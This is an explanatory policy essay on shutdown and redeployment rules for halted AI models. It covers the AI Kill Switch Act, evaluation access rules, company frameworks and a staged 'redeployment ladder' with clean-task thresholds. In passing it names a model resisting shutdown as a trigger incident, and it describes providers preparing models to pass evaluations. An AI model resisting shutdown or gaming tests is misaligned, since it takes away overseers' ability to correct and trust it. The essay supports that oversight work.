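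Some of the rules for the Commission's model evaluations would suit a release authority well. When the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. It can demand access to the model's weights. It can also require the provider to turn off logging of the Commission's tests, which would make it harder for the provider to prepare the model for those tests.

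The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would give the US Secretary of Homeland Security similar powers. It would require large developers to be able to suspend or shut down their models, and the Secretary could order them to do so after certain incidents, such as a model resisting a shutdown or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths. According to Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), the government has already halted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models without such a law, through export controls that Lieu cited as an example.

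The bill describes in some detail how to restrict a model but not how to redeploy it. The Secretary would consider graduated measures, including slowing the model, limiting access, disabling a capability and switching to an earlier version. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force during the review. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

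These procedures let a company argue that the order was wrong. A company that accepted the order and repaired its model three months later would have no formal way to ask to redeploy it. The Secretary could presumably lift the order, but the bill does not specify the evidence required. Its audits cover only whether the company carried out the order. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, so investigators could study the fault and the model could eventually return to use.

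Congress could borrow a simple fix from clinical holds, which come with written reasons and 30-day deadlines. It could require each shutdown order to state what the company must show to end it, and set a deadline for the Secretary to respond once the company has done so. Congress would also need to reconsider the bill's secrecy rule, which exempts the non-public information that companies submit from public records laws and could keep the public from seeing the evidence for redeploying a model.

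The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast also questioned whether the bill would cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes structured testing and the attack began inside a test.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that such rules could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's requirements and doing no more. The same could happen with a ladder of redeployment steps. If the law required 30,000 clean tasks, a company might choose 30,000 easy ones. This is a good argument against relying on fixed numbers alone, but it has less force when the release authority can refuse a model that has met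 them. At Three Mile Island, for example, the NRC's staff questioned the company's attitude after nearly all its tests had gone well.

California's law on frontier models and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither seems to specify how a halted model could return to use. California's permits for driverless cars come closer, because they gave Cruise a lower level of permission to fall back on, but they cover only vehicles.

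Congress may limit what states can add. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, would bar states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on developers. Broadband Breakfast reported that one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Without that change, a state probably could not require outside auditors to approve a halted model's redeployment.

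### What others have proposed

*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes a long literature search that found no numbers or solid framework for "what would have to be true to resume". The search, done with Claude's help, may have missed something. But companies do tend to promise in their policies that development will resume once the risk is "acceptable", without defining the word. The post gives one exception, RAND's five security levels for protecting a model's weights, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use.

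The closest proposal identified in the post comes from Alaga and Schuett, who would set a higher bar for resuming than for pausing. The ladder follows the same principle, since one serious breach stops the agent and restarting it takes thousands of clean tasks. According to the post, Alaga and Schuett do not define which safeguards would be adequate for each dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar structure and says this question needs more research.

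*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that Meta's framework has a detailed four-step process for pausing development but does not cover withdrawing a model after release, probably because Meta had been releasing its models openly.

O'Brien and colleagues go further than these on redeployment. They want a process for authorising it, with extensive testing that ideally involves outside auditors, and "an extremely high bar" for a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. One of their options is to ban redeployment until an independent review approves it. If no repair is good enough, they would retire the model.

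Their two scenarios are less cautious than the ladder. In one, the company limits requests for several months, with exceptions for approved safety-critical customers, and then lifts the limits. In the other, attackers use a leaked rival model to defeat a company's safeguards, and the company withdraws its model completely. It trains its defences against the leaked model, tests the repair, perhaps asks outsiders to certify the results, and restores the service. Neither scenario includes intermediate steps or a minimum wait. A careful repair might justify omitting them after a known attack, but it would do little about an undiscovered fault.

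O'Brien and colleagues mention a staged restart in a footnote on vaccine trials. After a participant falls ill, an independent safety board can recommend restarting the trial, keeping it stopped, or restarting it slowly with more testing. The redeployment ladder is an attempt to spell out the third option.

Other guidance recommends staged release but gives little advice on halts. Partnership on AI advises developers to try frontier models in limited, experimental settings before considering full deployment. The Australian Government's *Statement 35* requires its agencies to phase in AI systems, and suggests starting with some users or splitting traffic between the old and new versions. An agency could use the same method to bring back a halted system, but it would still have to choose its own exit criteria.

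A release authority could read a safety case at each step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) both tie each safety case to a particular operational context. Every step on the ladder changes that context, so an argument that was convincing for 300 staff would need new evidence for 3,000 outsiders. A single safety case for the whole return, written before step 1, would rest mostly on predictions about the later steps.

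The most precise rules come from work on ordinary machine-learning models, such as those that might score loan applications. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes a hold after every rollback, whose terms depend on the cause. If corrupted data caused the rollback, nobody may retrain the model during the hold, which ends early only after 200 clean inputs in a row. If a drop in accuracy caused it, an emergency override allows earlier retraining, but only if a minimum wait has passed, accuracy has become much worse and the data are clean.

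A ladder for agents could also match the hold to the cause. Nobody should be able to override the dwell time after a serious breach, but a run of minor ones might justify some discretion. An agent would need far more than 200 clean tasks, though. Two hundred clean inputs may show that a data feed is working again, but after 200 clean tasks the upper bound on an agent's rate of serious breaches would still be about 1.5 percent. At that rate, the 30 staff at step 1 could see several serious breaches a day.
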